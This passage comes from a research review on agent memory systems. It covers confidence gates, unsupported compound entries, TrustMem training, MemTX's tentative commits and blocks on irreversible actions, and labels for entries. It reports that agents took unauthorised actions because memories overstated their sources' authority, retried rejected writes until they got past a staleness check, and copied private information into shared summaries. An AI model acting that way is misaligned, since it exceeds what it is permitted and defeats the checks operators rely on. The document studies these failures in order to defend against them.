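Zhang and Li recommend five ratings and a threshold of 0.7. If the model rated "Silva moved" at 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 against the employee's remark, the average would be 0.58 and the gate would reject the entry. The entry "Silva may have moved" should score close to 1.

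Half the facts used to test the gate were false, usually because one detail had been changed, such as Germany instead of Sweden. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B. The rates for false facts can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Test | True facts saved | False facts saved | False share of saved facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short synthetic texts | 100% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Long conversations (LoCoMo-Contam) | 58% | 30% | 34.1% |
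| Conversations about personal details (MSC-Contam) | 93% | 54% | 36.7% |

Without a gate, half the saved facts would have been false. The gate worked almost perfectly on short, clear texts, but it let through 30% of the false facts in one set of real conversations and 54% in the other. With three other models, 19% to 40% of the facts saved from conversations were false. The gate also rejected 42% of the true facts in the long conversations, where the evidence for them was often implied or spread over many messages.

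These conversation tests were easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers had already put the true version of each fact into memory, where the gate could compare the false version with it. The false facts had wrong names, numbers or places, and none was simply missing a "may have", so it remains unclear how often the gate would catch the mistake about Silva.

Zhang and Li acknowledge that the gate may let through a plausible but wrong fact because the model consistently approves it. This is also the main weakness of other methods based on agreement across samples. On the synthetic texts, under a looser threshold, using ten ratings instead of one reduced the false share only from 6.9% to 5.6% for Qwen2.5-32B and made no difference for Llama 3.3 70B.

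As with other writes, using a single confidence threshold for every memory may be a mistake. *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026) proposes a rule based on both the fact's category and the level of confidence in it.

### When the parts are right and the whole is wrong

A check can also fail because it looks at each part of an entry separately and misses that the conversation doesn't support the combination. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) found an entry stating that a man named Tim had been learning the violin for about four months. The conversation mentioned that he was learning the violin, but the four months referred to playing the piano.

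The same could happen with Silva. Suppose a model reads in one message that Silva plans to move, and in another that Silva's last parcel came back. It might combine these into "Silva's parcel came back because Silva moved". For this to be true, the parcel must have come back, Silva must have moved, and the move must have caused the return. The messages support only the first.

Liu and Zhao examined 400 unedited memory entries that models had written from two collections of long conversations. Two models labelled the entries and a third settled disagreements. People who reviewed a sample agreed with 96% of the labels.

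The passages the writing model cited were not enough to support 42.5% of the entries in one collection and 51.0% in the other. Adding up to 12 more passages from earlier in the conversation provided the missing support for about 60% of these entries, and most of the rest remained unsupported. A gate that reads only the cited passages will therefore reject many good entries.

Three models then acted as gates on the 391 entries with clear labels, of which 313 had support and 78 didn't.

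| Model | What it checked | Unsupported entries admitted | Supported entries kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Cited passages | 84.6% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | More of the conversation | 80.8% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | The same, with a list of what must be true | 76.9% | 90.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Cited passages | 66.7% | 83.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | More of the conversation | 76.9% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | The same, with a list of what must be true | 59.0% | 93.9% |
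| Llama 3.3 70B | Cited passages | 83.3% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | More of the conversation | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | The same, with a list of what must be true | 88.5% | 97.4% |

Every gate admitted most of the unsupported entries. Without any gate, 19.9% of the saved entries would have been unsupported. The strictest gate, Gemma with a list, would have reduced that to about 13.5% while losing 19 good entries.

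A controlled experiment helps explain why. When the evidence for the parts was scattered across a conversation, Qwen caught only 8.6% of invalid combinations by judging the whole entry and 11.4% with a list. Replacing the passages behind the parts with irrelevant text of the same length reduced acceptance of the invalid entries from 65–88% to 0–10%, so the plausible parts, not the length of the text, were misleading the model.

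Asking a model to check more details can make it reject good entries. Liu and Zhao took supported entries and asked each model to verify four additional true statements. Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's hardly changed. An operator who adds items to a checklist should therefore measure how many good entries the gate still accepts.

Losing good entries also does harm. The researchers gave a model a correct entry, a distorted one or none, then asked questions that depended on the correct information. Compared with the correct entry, a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and a missing one by 93 to 99.5 points. These figures apply only to questions that nothing else in the prompt could answer. A missing entry is still usually safer for an agent that writes to records, because the agent can ask again,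 while a distorted entry gives it no reason to.

Entries can also change after the first write, as they did in a related analysis where models repeatedly rewrote their own memories. In Gemma's first extraction, 15.8% of entries changed an event's status (planned, uncertain or happened). By the fourth round, the share had risen to 78.1%. For Qwen, it rose from 12.0% to 92.6%. The mix of entries also varied between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase. Still, keeping the original messages and summarising those is safer than summarising a summary.

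### Training a model to update its memory

In *TrustMem*, Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make better memory updates. The model reads a text in chunks and can write, revise or delete entries after each one. A second model then scores the update on whether it kept the important information in the chunk, left valid older entries intact, and added only what the text or the existing memory supports.

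During training, the model proposes eight updates from the same chunk and existing memory. If the best and worst scores differ by enough, training makes the best update more likely and the worst one less likely. The model also gets a reward for how well the final memory answers questions. That reward alone is a poor guide to individual updates, because any of them could have caused a wrong answer.

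The table shows the share of updates with each kind of error. The figures for the best earlier method are calculated from the reductions the researchers report.

| Error | Best earlier method | TrustMem | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out important information | 13.5% | 8.08% | 40.1% |
| Damaged information or existing entries | 0.67% | 0.14% | 79.1% |
| Added something unsupported | 0.02% | 0.01% | 50.0% |

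The 50% reduction in unsupported additions is a drop from about two in ten thousand updates to one. GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model, judged these errors and may have missed some. On HaluMem, a separate benchmark of memory errors, TrustMem extracted only 56.7% of the facts it should have and omitted 48.6% of required updates, though this was the lowest omission rate among the systems compared.

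TrustMem's results are good evidence that feedback on individual updates helps. Removing the second model's score from the reward lowered the average result on memory tasks from 66.3 to 58.7. But training took two days on 32 high-end processors, and operators who use a model through an API usually can't train it this way. They can still control what happens to an entry after the model proposes it.

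### Holding an entry back until it is safe to act on

In *MemTX*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe that most memory systems treat saving a remark as accepting it as true. Their software, MemTX, sits between an agent and its memory and separates the two steps.

1. The agent saves a new entry as tentative. Other agents can't normally see it yet.
2. When the agent asks to commit the entry, the software first checks the evidence. The entry needs a confidence of at least 0.6, unless it comes from a source with an authority of at least 0.9 on a scale set by the operator.
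3. The software checks that the entry is valid at the current time.
4. It looks for conflicts with other entries about the same fact. If someone committed a different value after the agent started work, the agent's write fails. Otherwise, the source with more authority wins, and a tie between two sources goes to the user. This step also stops an agent from copying a private entry into a shared one, provided the agent declares where the content came from.
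5. It checks that nothing the entry was derived from is about to be withdrawn.
6. Before an irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the software looks for tentative entries that are still waiting. If there are any outside the set the agent started with, including the agent's own, it blocks the action until the agent commits or drops them.
7. If a committed entry later turns out to be wrong, the software follows the recorded links to everything derived from it. It withdraws dependent beliefs and sets summaries aside for rebuilding. For actions, it records whether somebody still has to reverse them or whether the effect is permanent.

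Suppose the agent saves "Silva moved" as tentative and then tries to email Silva a confirmation. Step 6 blocks the email. If the agent commits the entry and the employee later says that a different customer moved, step 7 finds the note "Harbour Street address out of date" and withdraws the note. The software can't recall an email already sent, but it records that the email was sent.

The evidence check passes any entry from a user, however low its confidence, because Li and colleagues assign user input an authority of at least 0.9. If a user said "I think Silva may have moved" and the agent stored it as "Silva moved" with a confidence of 0.3, the check would let it through.

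Li and colleagues built 90 test cases, 60 with a trap and 30 without, and compared MemTX with eight other methods. They also ran 24 simulated refund jobs and defined harm as an irreversible action based on a wrong value.

| Model | Success, MemTX | Success, best other method | Harm, MemTX | Harm, best other method | Legitimate actions allowed, MemTX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.2% | 0% | 25% | 97.8% |
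| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1% | 67.8% | 0% | 12.5% | 93.3% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4% | 83.3% | 0% | 25% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2% | 81.1% | 0% | 25% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 77.8% | 0% | 25% | 93.3% |

MemTX prevented all measured harm, even with GPT-5.5, where another method completed slightly more tasks. With MemTX, between 2% and 7% of legitimate actions didn't go through. The rates were identical for MemState, which doesn't block actions, so MemTX's blocking added no measurable obstruction in these cases.

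These tests used the weaker version of the block described in step 6. A stricter version also requires the memory to contain at least one entry that the software has promoted to "action-safe". Once the memory had built up such entries, applying the stricter version to every job made no clear difference, except that the weakest model failed two more of the 56 cases in a harder test. When the memory had none yet, the agents failed 13 to 17 more of those cases. The stricter version's protection is also limited because the action-safe entry can be unrelated to the action.

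The harder test also exposed two gaps. When an agent copied private information into a shared summary without declaring the source, every method failed every time, because the software had no link back to the source. When MemTX rejected an outdated write, some agents tried again. The second attempt started after the newer value had arrived, so it no longer counted as outdated. A gate should keep a record of the writes it rejects, as it should for a customer database.

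Li and colleagues designed both the protocol and the tests, so MemTX may do less well on failures they didn't think of. The tests are still useful for comparing MemTX's parts. Removing any one of the conflict check, the rule about private entries or the repair of derived entries lowered success by about 11 percentage points. Removing the confidence check changed no task outcome in a scripted run of the cases.

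### What an entry should carry

The entry about Silva could look like this:

```
CLAIM: J. Silva of Harbour Street may have moved
SOURCE: employee, in conversation
CERTAINTY: hedged
AS_OF: 2 March
DERIVED_FROM: message 118
```

The first four labels come from *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026), which tested whether such labels help a model keep the doubt when it shortens its notes. Kwon wrote 60 claims in two forms, with the doubt either in a labelled field or in brackets after the claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt in 30.3% of labelled notes and 14.4% of bracketed ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the bracketed note longer didn't help.

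Labels therefore help, but Haiku still left out the uncertainty in most cases. The test was hard because the model had to fit eight notes into at most 25 words. An operator can avoid the problem by storing the certainty in a separate database column, which the model can't shorten. The claim should still include "may have", because agents in the access experiments often ignored a tag beside a confident sentence. The column should describe how sure the speaker was, which can differ from how sure the model is that it understood them.

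Recording a fact's source by naming the user did little in the access experiments, but source labels worked well in *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared facts stated by a user with the same facts from elsewhere, such as a third-party report. In 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory instructions, stored entries sometimes implied more authority than their sources had.

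They then had a model find the message each entry came from, and used code to turn the speaker's role into a label for what the entry could authorise. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to 0%, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%. The likely difference is that these labels covered what an agent may do with the entry, not just who said it. The researchers chose the model for this test partly because it took few unauthorised actions when given correct labels, so other models may do worse.

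Code should enforce the label on any write that matters. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) describes one way to do this at retrieval. A model assigns each entry attributes, such as the kind of statement and its certainty, and fixed rules determine whether the entry reaches the prompt. The rules exclude unverified facts when their status is unclear.

The evidence that recording a date helps is weaker. The mem0 entry about Alice included the approximate date of her promotion, and the agent still acted on the entry after she had lost the role. Removing MemTX's check on validity dates made no difference in its scripted tests. Existing benchmarks may be bad at measuring this. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) found no question in two widely used memory benchmarks that depends on noticing that a user described something as temporary. Until better tests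 exist, it is sensible to use dates in rules enforced by code, such as one requiring the agent to confirm any remark about an address once it is 30 days old.

Recording what an entry was derived from has better support. The 11-point loss in MemTX without repair is evidence for it, and *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) found that consulting the recorded reasons for stored verdicts was nearly as safe as rechecking everything, with 37% fewer checks. Entries should also keep their history. In *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026), a new value replaces the old one for everyday use, but the old value stays available with its origin, so a wrong update can be undone. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which presents a competing system, lists mem0 among the products that lose this information when they update a fact.

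Complete links between entries and their sources are hard to get. In Liu and Zhao's audit, the passages that models cited were insufficient for almost half of the entries, so an agent that lists its own sources will leave some out. The software running the agent can instead log every message and memory entry that was in the prompt when the model wrote the new entry. That list will include items the model didn't use, so withdrawing "Silva moved" would send some unrelated entries for rechecking. This is better than leaving a note about Silva's address in place because the agent omitted its source.
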